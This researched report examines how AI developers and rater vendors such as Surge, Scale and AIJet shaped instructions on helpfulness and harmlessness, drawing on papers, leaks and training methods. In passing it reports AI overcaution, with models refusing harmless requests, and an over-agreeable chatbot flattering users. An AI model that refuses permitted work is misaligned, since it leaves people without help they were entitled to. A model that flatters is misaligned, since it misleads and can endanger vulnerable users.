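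OpenAI and Anthropic shared a vocabulary. Ouyang and colleagues adapted the three qualities from a 2021 Anthropic paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues, which called for assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless. Askell was also an author of the InstructGPT paper because of earlier work at OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown worked on both OpenAI's 2019 study with Scale and Anthropic's 2022 dataset. Publications and job changes are enough to explain the shared terms, even if no vendor spread them.

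OpenAI and Anthropic also both wanted raters to reward humility. When someone asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that such hedging came partly from their instructions to raters. Anthropic told its workers that the assistant should be "appropriately humble" but shouldn't fill time with chatter. If both companies' chatbots hedged, similar instructions would be enough to explain it. Both companies also used Upwork, so a few freelancers may have worked for each, but each company vetted and instructed its freelancers itself.

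Published papers also contained practical advice that rival developers could use without hiring the same raters. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic concluded that asking raters to choose the more harmful answer had made it difficult to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, because the data covered bad behavior thoroughly but provided little information about good behavior. They recommended that other developers have raters mostly choose the better answer.

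### A disagreement over what "harmless" means

BeaverTails provides the most detailed published account of a disagreement about safety between a research team and a vendor. AIJet Data selected 70 people from about 200 candidates, all of whom had passed China's College English Test. To join the project, they had to match at least 90% of the Peking University research team's answers on a screening test. AIJet's reviewers checked every batch before delivery. The research team still rejected everything AIJet delivered in the first two weeks, and AIJet urgently asked for several face-to-face meetings.

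Much of the trouble came from harmful questions that received harmless answers. At first, raters judged whether an exchange was safe and ranked the answers in the same step. They and the researchers disagreed on whether a factually wrong answer counted as harmful, and on how an assistant should discuss subjects such as gun control and marijuana legalization. Harmlessness rankings are useless if the safety labels they depend on are wrong, so the team had to discard much of the early ranking data.

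The researchers then split the work into two stages. Raters first checked each exchange against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation, self-harm and animal abuse, and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They next ranked the answers, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. Ji and colleagues say the change raised agreement during quality checks by about 15%. Over two months, agreement between the researchers and the vendor rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. AIJet also collected raters' questions and discussed them with the researchers almost daily in April and May.

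Another developer could easily have decided some of the final rules differently. A false statement counted as harmful only if it concerned personal safety, law or morality. The guidelines marked one answer as safe even though it confused the events of January 6, 2021 in Washington with a Ukrainian election. Flat refusals were also safe, but raters were to rank them below answers that gave advice, facts or moral guidance. The helpfulness ranking ignored law and morality, so the most detailed plan for a crime ranked first.

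AIJet had experience in text labeling, and its workers had passed a test based on the researchers' answers, but they still didn't share the client's idea of harmlessness. They learned it through rejected batches and a redesigned task. This suggests that a client who cares about a safety rule can impose it on a vendor, given enough time and money. But this was only one project, run by a university with a vendor that isn't among the main suppliers to American developers.

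The final agreement figure may also be too high. The researchers sampled at least 10% of each batch after AIJet's reviewers had approved it, and people checking a finished label may accept one they wouldn't have chosen themselves. In the larger version of the dataset, individual raters agreed about 82% of the time on whether an exchange was safe, but only 61% of the time on which of two answers was more harmless. The 14 categories helped raters recognize danger but left a lot of room for judgment when they compared two answers.

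BeaverTails also took many of its questions from red-team conversations that Anthropic had published. Ji and colleagues had a different model answer them, and AIJet's raters judged the new answers under Peking University's rules.

### How much vendors shaped the instructions

In the early OpenAI papers, OpenAI, as the client, clearly controlled the instructions. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions partly aligned InstructGPT to their own preferences. For WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues had raters weigh five considerations in order, starting with whether an answer contained unsupported claims and ending with how much irrelevant material it included. The WebGPT instructions hardly covered refusals, except that raters could flag a question the model shouldn't answer.

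Surge had more control in Bowman and colleagues' study, where Anthropic left the participants' qualification, training and payment to the vendor. Three Surge employees, including its founder Edwin Chen, are listed as authors, but the paper credits them with recruiting and managing the participants and mentions no role in designing the experiment. Participants answered multiple-choice questions, so Surge had little opportunity to influence what counted as a good answer. WebGPT and this study show that Surge worked for both OpenAI and Anthropic within about a year, but neither paper describes Surge carrying a safety rule from one company to the other.

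AIJet had a more limited influence on the BeaverTails project. Its complaints about the rejected batches led to the meetings with the researchers, who later changed the format of the task. The contract required 90% agreement for work to be accepted, partly because demanding 100% would not have been commercially viable for the vendor, according to Ji and colleagues. Neither the complaints nor the commercial limits gave AIJet a say in what counted as harmful.

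Surge's website carries a client testimonial about the company's help with tasks and guidelines. The testimonial is marketing, and "help with guidelines" could mean drafting the rules or just pointing out an unclear sentence. It makes it more plausible that vendors give advice, which they have obvious commercial reasons to do, but it doesn't establish that any advice concerned safety or that two clients received the same advice. The papers, however, may understate the vendors' role, because researchers writing up their own project have little reason to dwell on a supplier's suggestions.

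### What developers stopped publishing

Later documents contain much less of this information. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) looked for answers to ten questions in the public documentation of six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. The questions included who chose the aims of training, how the company recruited and prepared raters, and what raters should do when two aims conflicted. Most of the answers came from the InstructGPT paper, Anthropic's 2022 paper and Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2. Developers' newer reports and system cards, which accompany a model's release and describe its abilities and risks, mostly cover test results and new features.

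| Developer | Fullest account of raters | Latest documents that Chalkidis examined |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | InstructGPT (2022) | GPT-5 (August 2025): nothing on who the raters were |
| Anthropic | Helpful and harmless data (2022) | Claude 4 (May 2025): outside platforms engage and manage the workers |
| Google | Gemini 1 (2023), with general statements on diversity and responsible sourcing | Gemini 2.5 (March 2025): nothing further |
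| Meta | Llama 2 (2023), with a multi-step entry test | Llama 4 (April 2025): some human-made data came from unnamed vendors |

OpenAI stopped describing its raters and instructions in detail early, with GPT-4 in 2023. It said it had collected more comparisons but didn't describe the people who made them, and it no longer explained how raters should weigh helpfulness against harm. Google never gave a full account. Anthropic's statement about outside platforms resembles the one it made for Claude 3 and doesn't specify whether Surge, Scale or another company did the work.

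Chalkidis worries that developers' silence about their raters hides the workers' part in building the models. Developers may also publish less to protect a competitive advantage, or because AI feedback has replaced part of the human judging, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, where a model applies written principles. But a company that publishes less about its raters doesn't necessarily have fewer of them.

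The developers of all six model families still pursue some version of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. Chalkidis calls Askell and colleagues an "undeclared authority" for the whole industry, because developers adopted their three aims with little debate. Alibaba's documents for Qwen 2.5 list truthfulness, helpfulness, harmlessness, conciseness, relevance and the avoidance of bias among the labeling criteria. Such lists are weak evidence that a vendor standardized anything, because developers could have taken the criteria from a published paper, and OpenAI and Anthropic had already used the same words while giving raters opposite tasks.

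The detailed papers became rare just as the vendors' business was growing. They cover Scale and Surge when those companies supplied small groups of raters to research teams, and none covers Mercor. Developers have kept most of their later instructions confidential, and outsiders know them mainly from leaks.

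## What leaked rater instructions show

Most leaked instructions got out through carelessness. Surge and Scale both kept project documents in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open, and reporters read some of them in 2025. In September 2026 the news site 404 Media obtained newer documents from work on ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. These documents are a small, accidental sample. Reporters also chose which passages to quote, so the published extracts probably contain more about sex and crime than typical guidelines do. Nobody outside the companies has shown which models were trained on the resulting ratings.

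### Surge AI's safety guidance

Surge's "Updated Safety Guidance" is the best candidate for a set of safety rules that a vendor applied across several clients. *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (Blum, 2025), an article in the business magazine Inc., describes the 83-page document, which Surge had last updated on July 16, 2024. In the introduction, Surge told raters that most of the changes allowed "the chatbots" to do more than before. The plural suggests that the rules covered more than one model, and Blum does not link the document to a particular client.

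Many of the rules separate general explanations from usable instructions. A chatbot had to refuse a request for how to break into an office building, but could explain in broad terms how burglars get in. It could discuss how manufacturers make guns, but not how to make one with a 3D printer. Surge also barred an essay accusing gay people of pushing an agenda, but allowed a joke about gay people if it insulted nobody, because the user might only want harmless humor.

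Raters still had to use judgment. Thomas le Bonniec, who studies digital labor at the Polytechnic Institute of Paris, argued to Blum that raters had to work out whether a user was curious or dangerous. The technology site Futurism pointed out that "illegal" is a vague standard when laws differ between countries, and Surge's raters live in about 50 of them. Surge appealed to raters' own opinions only as a check against being too strict. It warned raters that if they were marking answers unsafe but personally found them acceptable, they might be misreading the rules or overthinking.

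The guidance on medicine was surprisingly strict for a document meant to loosen the rules. It prohibited all medical advice and supplied a stock reply referring the user to a professional. If Surge's clients had followed this rule, their chatbots would have refused to say what to take for a headache, but ChatGPT and Claude didn't refuse such questions in 2024. Either Surge meant something narrow by "medical advice", or the rule had little effect on those products.

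Surge also told raters that claims of AI taking over the world weren't dangerous content and should be marked "Unrelated to Safety". Blum took this to mean that superintelligent AI was no cause for concern, and le Bonniec saw a "techno-solutionist" way of thinking in it. Both interpretations seem to read too much into a rule for sorting text. A chatbot that predicts an AI takeover isn't helping anyone build a weapon, so a rater could file the prediction outside the safety categories and still believe it. The rule does show how narrowly this work defined "safety". If guidance like this gave developers a common safety practice, that practice covered what chatbots may talk about, not whether a model might deceive people or escape their control.

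Surge took the document offline after Blum asked about it. A spokesperson called it "several years old" and "purely for our internal research". The first claim is hard to reconcile with an update only a year before Inc.'s report, though Surge may have written the original much earlier. The second conflicts with Blum's description of the document as guidance for workers who train chatbots before their commercial release. It could still be true, since a data company has good reason to train its own experimental models. If so, the rules may never have applied to a client's project, and could have reached clients only through the habits of raters who later worked for them.

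Even if Surge wrote the rules, it may have been responding to demand. In early 2024, as Varnham O'Regan and Huang reported in *Meta Wants Llama 3 to Handle Contentious Questions*, Meta's senior leadership thought the safeguards on its Llama 2 model made it too "safe". The model refused many questions that Meta had classed as controversial. Meta was one of Surge's clients, and Surge loosened its guidance a few months later. No evidence connects Meta's concern to Surge's change, and several developers were probably hearing the same complaint from users. But if a vendor did turn one client's wish for fewer refusals into general guidance, that would be standardization through a shared supplier, with a client as the source.

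### Orders from Google, Meta and xAI

In a 46-page guide to one of its safety projects, which Business Insider reported on in 2025, Scale told raters not to use their own judgment of what was harmful. Anthropic's researchers had instead let workers interpret "harmless" for themselves in 2022. Raters who follow an instruction like Scale's have little opportunity to apply one client's idea of harm to another client's data. Following it takes practice, as researchers at Peking University found with AIJet's raters.

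Scale's largest leak, in June 2025, mostly concerned the quality of answers. Business Insider read thousands of pages in 85 documents, some of which anyone with the link could also edit. Ticong (2025), in *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, summarizes what they contained:

- Google had at least seven confidential manuals there. They described specific weaknesses of Bard, its chatbot at the time, such as difficulty with complex questions, and explained how raters should deal with them.
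- Meta's files included labeled audio clips for training a chatbot's speech, along with standards for how expressive the voice should be.
- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had at least ten projects. One of them, Project Xylophone, used 700 prompts on a wide range of subjects to improve the chatbot's conversation.

Google and xAI declined to comment, and Meta didn't respond. Scale said it was investigating and had disabled public sharing of documents from its systems.

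These files fit fairly well with the view that vendors simply carry out their clients' instructions. The same vendor worked for Google, which wanted help with hard questions, Meta, which wanted a livelier voice, and xAI, which wanted better conversation. Google had also given instructions for Bard to other suppliers. In 2023, raters at Appen and Accenture showed Bloomberg internal training documents containing Google's complicated rules for assessing the chatbot, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. At least three companies therefore worked from Google's instructions for Bard. In a statement carried by Fortune (2023), Google stressed factuality and reducing bias, and said that raters were only one of several ways it improved its AI.

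According to Business Insider, Scale's files also showed Google using ChatGPT to improve Bard. This practice can make rivals' chatbots more alike even if the vendor has no opinion of its own. Raters who learn to treat ChatGPT's answers as the standard will tend to reward Bard for whatever ChatGPT does well, and perhaps for matching its layout and tone. But Google chose that standard, and it could have hired a vendor that had never worked for OpenAI to do the same work.

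Meta also wrote long safety rules itself. Business Insider reported on Meta's rules for flirtatious and sensitive prompts, and in August 2025 Reuters obtained a much longer document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Reuters described it as more than 200 pages defining what Meta's staff and contractors should accept from its chatbots when building and training them. The software developer Simon Willison quoted that description on his blog and called such documents some of the best available on how these systems can be expected to behave (Willison, 2025). The standards had allowed "romantic or sensual" chats with children. TechRadar's *Meta’s AI chatbot guidelines leak raises questions about child safety* reported that Meta confirmed the document was authentic and removed some of the most troubling sections.

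Some of Meta's standards resemble Surge's guidance. Meta told its staff and contractors that chatbots must not encourage users to break the law or give definitive medical, legal or financial advice, according to eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children*. Surge barred encouraging harmful illegal acts and giving medical advice, though its wording on medicine didn't leave room for tentative suggestions, as Meta's "definitive" does. The resemblance is weak evidence of a common source, because any company worried about lawsuits would want some rule on these subjects.

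### A list that Anthropic says it never saw

The clearest case of a vendor making a rule for a client is a Surge spreadsheet of websites that raters could and couldn't use while helping to train Anthropic's Claude, which Business Insider published in July 2025. It allowed more than 120 sites and barred more than 50, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*. The approved sites included Bloomberg, the Mayo Clinic and the National Institutes of Health. Surge barred The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal and Reddit.

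Anthropic said that Surge had created the list without its involvement and that it hadn't known the list existed. Surge declined to comment on that, but said it took data security seriously and was investigating the leak. The full replies are in beSpacific's *Here's the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic's AI*, an extract from Business Insider's report. Anthropic had a legal interest in distancing itself from the list, because Reddit was suing it over alleged misuse of data and many of the approved sites restricted the use of their content. The Mayo Clinic, Cornell University and Morningstar all said they had no agreement with Anthropic for such use.

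If Anthropic's account is accurate, Surge decided which publications raters working on Claude would treat as good sources, and Anthropic didn't notice. That is more influence than any vendor has in the published papers. Surge's choices could have affected which facts Claude learned to give and which sources it learned to rely on.

The list doesn't seem to have ranked sites by reliability, however. *Here's the List of Websites Gig Workers Used to Fine-Tune Anthropic's AI* (Price, 2025) reports that it approved ten American universities, including Harvard, Yale, Northwestern and the University of Chicago. Yet Surge barred Stanford. According to Tom's Guide, the most likely reason for the exclusions was licensing or copyright. A vendor worried about copyright might well give raters the same list on every project, but this one was found among materials for Anthropic, and no other client's copy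 has been found.

Surge's other documents from the project describe more ordinary aims. Raters were to help Claude sound more human, avoid "offensive" statements and cite documents more accurately. The first aim concerns tone, and the second could cover both politeness and safety.

### Instructions from 2026

OpenAI's recent instructions cover both style and problems particular to its own products. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes hundreds of contractors who read real conversations with ChatGPT, summarize what the user wants, then rate and critique several possible answers. The ideal answer reflects the user's intention, gives accurate help and has a clear, natural and "appropriately warm" style.

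Raters on Project Lily also train ChatGPT to flatter users less and to avoid presenting itself as a person. OpenAI had reason to care about flattery because several lawsuits alleged that its excessively agreeable GPT-4o model had contributed to suicides. Lambert found that buyers often didn't think to mention flattery in their criteria. By 2026 OpenAI did mention it, having learned to do so from its own product's failures without needing a vendor to suggest it.

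Project Lily's raters escalate tasks with possible safety concerns or personal information, and don't decide what to do about dangerous conversations themselves. Cox distinguishes the project from OpenAI's review of users who seem to be planning to hurt others. OpenAI told Cox that it filters out personal information before raters see a conversation, but acknowledged that the filter misses some. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models.

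Microsoft's instructions for Copilot rely much more on raters' taste. Cox (2026) reports in *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts* that at least hundreds of contractors compare edited images and choose the better one. One set of instructions tells them to "Trust your intuition" and to go with their first impression when in doubt. The stated reason is that people notice small differences in quality that they find hard to describe.

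The contractors had to apply this advice to sexual edits of pictures of real women and to images promoting anorexia. They judged how well Copilot had carried out each request, and some complained about the work on an internal message board. A rater could consider a picture harmful and still mark it as the better edit. Microsoft may enforce its limits elsewhere, through filters or other training data, but a model would learn nothing about refusing from these comparisons.

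Some newer instructions do not involve conversation at all. Storyboard18, an Indian trade publication, reported that in January 2026 OpenAI was asking contractors to describe tasks from their past jobs and upload the files they had produced. OpenAI told them to remove confidential and personal information first, using a tool it specified. The company declined to comment. Such work could give several developers similar standards for a good spreadsheet or legal memo without changing their rules on refusals.

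### Rules about harm and rules about tone

The documents differ in who wrote them and in how much they leave to raters:

| Document or project | Who wrote the rules | Harm and refusals | Tone and quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge, "Updated Safety Guidance" | Surge, apparently for several chatbots | Refuse usable instructions for crimes, attacks on protected groups and all medical advice | A stock reply for medical questions |
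| Scale, safety project guide | Scale, perhaps on a client's orders | Raters must not use their own judgment of harm | None reported |
| Scale's files for Google | Google | None reported | Better answers to complex questions, with ChatGPT as a reference |
| Meta, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards" | Meta | No encouragement of crime; no definitive medical, legal or financial advice | Romantic talk allowed |
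| Surge's files for Anthropic | Surge wrote the website list; the rest is unclear | Avoid "offensive" statements | Sound more human; cite documents accurately |
| OpenAI, Project Lily | Unclear, but for OpenAI's product | Escalate possible safety concerns | Natural, "appropriately warm", less flattering |
| Microsoft, Copilot images | Unclear, but for Microsoft's product | Not part of the task | Follow first impressions |

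The rules on harm tend to be long and specific, with worked examples, and Scale told raters to set their own views aside. The advice on tone leaves more to the rater's judgment. Two raters can easily disagree about what counts as "appropriately warm", and they may rely on habits from other projects to decide. This supports the expectation that a shared pool of raters would spread product-quality conventions more than safety rules.

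The support is modest, because the documents come from different years and were written for different tasks. It would be unfair to treat a short passage about comparing pictures as Microsoft's whole policy on tone. Some clients are also very precise about style. The Hans India's *Meta Contractors Accessed Private AI Chats Containing Personal Data* reports that Meta had written standards for expressive speech and that its contractors worked on two projects, Omni, which was meant to increase users' engagement, and PQPE, in which the chatbot adapted its answers to earlier conversations or social media profiles. A client with goals this specific is less likely to end up with a vendor's default style.

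Among the leaked safety guidance, only Surge's appears to have applied to several clients, and Surge denies that it did. No refusal rule in the leaks appears first in a vendor's documents and later, in the same wording, in two clients' instructions. With so few documents, this is only weak evidence against vendors spreading such rules.

### What raters knew about their clients

Code names hid clients less well than vendors intended. Contractors told Business Insider that they could recognize whom they were working for, and Ticong notes that some of Scale's files still carried Google's branding. Smith (2025) reported in Fortune that four people who reviewed Meta's chatbot conversations through the platforms Outlier and Alignerr said they saw unredacted personal data more often on Meta's projects than on similar ones for other clients. So at least some raters knew they were working for rival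 companies and noticed differences between them.

Contractors at Scale also said that they kept access to documents from old projects. A rater on a new job could therefore have reopened a previous client's manual, which confidentiality agreements are supposed to prevent. There is reason to doubt that many did so to settle hard cases, because their pay and future work depend on satisfying the current client, and another company's rules would often give the wrong answer. An old manual would be more tempting where the current instructions didn't cover a case.

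Scale's own records of its workers may have mattered more, if managers used them to staff later projects. The open spreadsheets included labels such as "high quality", "low quality" and "cheating", and one file was titled "Good and Bad Folks". The files don't show whether managers used a worker's label from a Google project when staffing one for Meta.

Vendors do have at least one rule that applies to all clients, a ban on cheating. Mercor told Cox (2026) that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it catches. Cox's article, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, describes how the ban is enforced on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than 10,000 contractors. Reviewers look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work. They may not rely on AI detectors or use AI themselves,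 even to correct their grammar. They also may not tell suspected cheaters what raised suspicion.

The rule against chatbot-written answers protects developers from unintended convergence. If raters for two developers secretly use the same chatbot to write their answers, its phrasing and refusal patterns can enter both companies' training data. One contractor said people in the workforce used AI "all the time". It isn't clear how much of that work gets past the reviewers.

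Another contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst ones. The contractor doubted this made much difference with hundreds of others rating too, and was mostly right. If 200 people rate equally often, and 199 of them choose the better answer 80% of the time while one never does, the overall share falls only to 79.6%. But five people did about half the rating for WebGPT, and a single saboteur could do real damage on a project like that.

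## How much of the purchased work concerned safety

Most of the human ratings that developers bought were about whether an answer was helpful, correct and clear, according to published breakdowns of training data. Safety probably accounted for between a tenth and a quarter of the comparisons in the early large datasets. Some leading developers have since handed much of the safety judging to models.

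### Safety data in the published mixtures

Anthropic's 2022 dataset is the easiest to divide, because its workers did the helpfulness and harmlessness tasks separately. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its openly released chatbot, counts 122,387 comparisons on helpfulness and 43,966 on harmlessness in the public version. About 26% of the comparisons therefore concerned safety.

Meta bought far more comparisons for Llama 2 itself. Its raters delivered 1,418,091 in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356. They had separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety, but Meta published only the combined total. The best clue to the split is an experiment in which Meta's researchers trained models on about 900,000 helpfulness samples and up to 100,000 safety samples. If those samples came from the 1.4 million comparisons, between 7% and 37% of the comparisons were about safety.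 The true share is probably near 7%, since the researchers described the 100,000 samples as their total safety data.

Meta also trained Llama 2's safety reward model on all of Anthropic's public harmlessness comparisons. Because the data was free to download, Meta could use the judgments Anthropic's raters had made about harm without needing to share a vendor with Anthropic.

Meta's breakdowns of its Llama 3 comparisons and written examples don't show what share concerned safety. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) divides the comparisons into general English (82%), coding (7%), reasoning and tools (6%) and other languages (5%), with no separate category for safety. Meta also reported adding dangerous prompts, and harmless prompts that resembled them, to its preference data, but it either counted these under general English or left them out of the breakdown. The breakdown of written examples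 covers only what Meta called the "helpfulness" mix.

The chipmaker Nvidia has published three datasets with ratings from Scale AI's workers, and none of them includes a score for safety.

| Dataset | Human judgments | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, public comparisons (2022) | 166,353 comparisons | 26% |
| Meta, Llama 2 (2023) | 1,418,091 comparisons | Unclear; 10% in one experiment |
| Nvidia, HelpSteer (2023) | 37,120 scored answers | No safety score |
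| Meta, Llama 3 (2024) | Percentages only | Unclear; no separate row |
| Nvidia, HelpSteer2 (2024) | 21,362 scored answers | No safety score; raters flagged unsafe content |
| Nvidia, HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | 40,476 compared pairs | None; Nvidia filtered out unsafe tasks |

We can't infer what a typical customer ordered from Nvidia's datasets, because Nvidia set out to collect data on helpfulness. Meta's and Anthropic's datasets are better evidence, but they date from 2022 to 2024.

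All these totals also leave out labels for filters, which can be entirely about safety. Starting in November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages describing sexual abuse, violence and hate speech to Sama, whose workers in Kenya labeled them. OpenAI wanted the labels for a tool that would detect such text in training data and in a chatbot's answers. Billy Perrigo, who investigated the project for Time magazine in 2023, found three contracts worth about $200,000 in total. The contracts were very small for this trade, but a filter can affect every conversation a chatbot has. Sama ended the work in February 2022, months ahead of schedule.

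### What Scale's raters scored for Nvidia

Nvidia's *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) used about 200 American raters to score answers from 0 to 4 on five qualities: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The raters first took a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample answers. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used the same five qualities and about 1,000 raters. By the third dataset, Nvidia was also asking raters to check that computer code had enough comments and followed established coding styles. Nvidia wrote down these product-quality conventions in detail.

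Scale had some part in how raters applied the rating criteria. At the start of work on Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset, raters' agreement on helpfulness was only 0.47 on a measure that adjusts for chance and gives more weight to large disagreements. Nvidia and Scale then worked through unclear cases together, such as whether ratings of coherence should consider earlier turns of a conversation. Scale also removed the work of raters who often disagreed with the others. Agreement rose to 0.71. Nvidia and Scale eventually discarded about half of all the scores.

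Raters' written explanations for their choices were mostly about substance. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that 90.1% of the explanations mentioned factors close to the five qualities, 5.9% mentioned style, and 1.4% mentioned flattery or similar factors. Nvidia's researchers credited their instructions to focus on substance. However, raters swayed by a neat layout may not notice its effect or may not want to write it down, so the true influence of style could well be larger.

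Two findings suggest that the choice of vendor matters even when the client writes the rules. While collecting written examples for Llama 2, Meta found that different platforms and vendors could lead to markedly different model performance, but it didn't name the vendors or say what the differences were. Nvidia's evidence is more specific but weaker. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Scale's raters often called one answer clearly better, while raters from the other vendor, Translated, more often chose "slightly better". Nvidia's researchers suspected that Scale trains its raters, perhaps unintentionally, to make stronger judgments. They also noted that Translated's raters may have had easier prompts, on which the models differed less. In an earlier set of Nvidia comparisons, on answers that Scale's raters had scored, raters also favored "slightly better". If Scale's raters made those comparisons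 too, the prompts are the likelier explanation.

Raters' judgments of safety seem to depend less on taste. When three people independently checked Llama 2's answers for safety violations, their agreement averaged 0.92 on a scale similar to Nvidia's. When they compared its helpfulness with that of other chatbots, agreement was between 0.37 and 0.55. Part of the gap comes from the tasks, since raters can easily agree that answers are safe when nearly all of them are. But the gap fits the expectation that vendors' habits matter less for safety than for style.

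### How safety judgments moved from raters to models

Later in 2022, Anthropic found a way to do without human ratings of harm. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) began with a chatbot trained only to be helpful, using human ratings, so it would help with nearly anything. They gave it 182,831 red-team prompts, 42,496 written by people and 140,335 by a model.

One prompt was a request for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, and the chatbot recommended an app. The researchers then had it criticize its answer according to a written principle drawn at random from a list of 16. The chatbot wrote that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbor's privacy and might be illegal, then revised its answer to advise against it. The researchers repeated this cycle four times for each prompt, then trained a new model on the revisions and on ordinary helpful answers.

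In the second stage, the new model generated two answers to every red-team prompt. Another model estimated the probability that each was better according to a randomly drawn principle, such as which answer a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The reward model learned to match these probabilities. If answer A got 70%, for example, the reward model would learn to score it about 0.85 higher than answer B (the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3). A human vote would have recorded only that A won. The rest of the training was ordinary reinforcement learning.

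The reward model learned from 182,831 of these AI judgments on harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, which made up about 43% of the total. People made none of the comparisons on harm, but they wrote nearly a quarter of the red-team prompts, and Surge's workers tested the finished models in about 18,400 further comparisons. Anthropic's earlier raters had rewarded dodging, and its earlier chatbot had learned to say "I can't answer that". Anthropic had since changed its idea of a good refusal, so Surge's workers followed its instruction to prefer an answer that explained the objection over an equally harmless one that dodged the question.

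Model judges can also come to favor a particular style. After too much training, Anthropic's chatbot became preachy and started adding phrases like "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its answers to hostile prompts.

OpenAI wanted more detailed control than general principles could give. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reports that some human raters who ranked replies to messages about self-harm preferred the ones with a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to someone in another country. If several developers had given the same raters instructions with as little detail, their models could all have ended up with this flaw.

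OpenAI's solution was to break its policy into simple statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticizes the user". A model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and training adds these estimates to the ordinary reward:

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Each φ is one of the probabilities, and each w is a weight for how much the statement counts for or against the answer. Suppose two refusals both have a helpfulness score of 0.5 and a 90% chance of containing an apology, which has a weight of 1. The first has a 10% chance of criticizing the user and the second has an 80% chance, and criticism has a weight of −2. The first refusal gets 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.2 = 1.2 and the second gets 0.5 + 0.9 − 1.6 = −0.2, so the chatbot learns to refuse without criticizing the user.

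OpenAI's researchers labeled only 518 answers themselves for this method, to check and adjust the judging model. The resulting chatbot scored 97.1 on a measure that combines safety with usefulness. A chatbot trained on human safety ratings scored 91.7, while one trained without safety ratings scored 95.8. The human ratings made the model safer but also made it refuse too many harmless requests. The test used a simplified policy that covered only erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm.

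For Llama 3, Meta still got most of its safety data from people at its vendors, although it found the data prone to errors and inconsistencies, particularly where its policies were subtle. It built AI tools to help check the work. It also wrote its own guideline on the tone of refusals, then had models and people rewrite older examples to match. By 2024, both OpenAI and Meta had written rules on how a refusal should sound, which reduced the influence of vendors' habits.

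In OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), the model learns the text of the safety rules, whereas in Constitutional AI the rules only produced the labels. OpenAI first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data. It then gives the model prompts along with the relevant rules, and the model reasons about the rules before answering. OpenAI removes the rules from these transcripts and trains the model on the rest, so that it learns to recall the rules without being shown them. A reward model that is given the rules then scores further answers. None of these steps requires human-labeled answers.

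The method spread quickly without a vendor. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes two later projects, SafeChain and STAR-1, that used a similar strategy and built their own collections of harmful prompts, reasoning and refusals.

Anthropic and OpenAI now also publish the documents that guide this training. In January 2026 Anthropic released a much longer constitution for Claude, which explains the reasons behind its principles. Claude uses it to generate training data, including rankings of possible answers. OpenAI first published its equivalent, the Model Spec, in 2024. It contains hard rules that users can't override and defaults they can change, on matters such as tone. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can propose changes, that dozens have written parts of the text, and that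 staff from across the company approve the final version. It doesn't name data vendors among the contributors. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list an August 2026 revision that clarified how ChatGPT should relate to teenagers and handle false premises.

These documents don't fully describe how the companies train their models. OpenAI says the Model Spec leaves out the details of training and that its released models don't yet follow it completely. Human raters may still do a lot of the work between the written rules and the trained model, as they do on OpenAI's Project Lily. But when a developer writes its own safety rules and has a model apply them, a vendor has little chance to add its own. Rivals can also read the published rules directly.

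### What vendors sell now

The vendors have kept growing even though models now do much of the judging. According to 茄子's summary, Mercor had revenue of 4.16 billion yuan (roughly $600 million) in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Reuters reported in 2025 that Surge took in over $1 billion in 2024. Neither figure separates safety work from the rest, but the products in demand are mostly meant to make models more capable.

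One of these products is the expert-written rubric. A lawyer might write one for reviewing a lease that adds points for finding the renewal deadline and deducts points for citing a repealed law. A model then uses the rubric to grade thousands of answers. Like the statements in OpenAI's safety method, a rubric puts a judgment into writing, so the client can read it and object. Unlike those statements, it may have started as a draft by someone at the vendor.

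The other main product is the RL environment, which Mercor, Surge, Turing and specialized startups now sell. Barber and Denain describe several kinds. In one, the model must fix a bug in a piece of software, and the grader runs tests to check the fix. In another, the model must produce a table of revenue by region in an imitation of Excel. Coding remains a major source of demand, and demand for office tasks, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, is growing fast.

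A single task usually costs between $200 and $2,000, but a very complex one can cost $20,000. The total value of Sama's three contracts with OpenAI would therefore buy between 100 and 1,000 ordinary tasks today. A copy of a website costs around $20,000, and a good replica of a product like Slack can cost $300,000. Barber and Denain cite a 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year.

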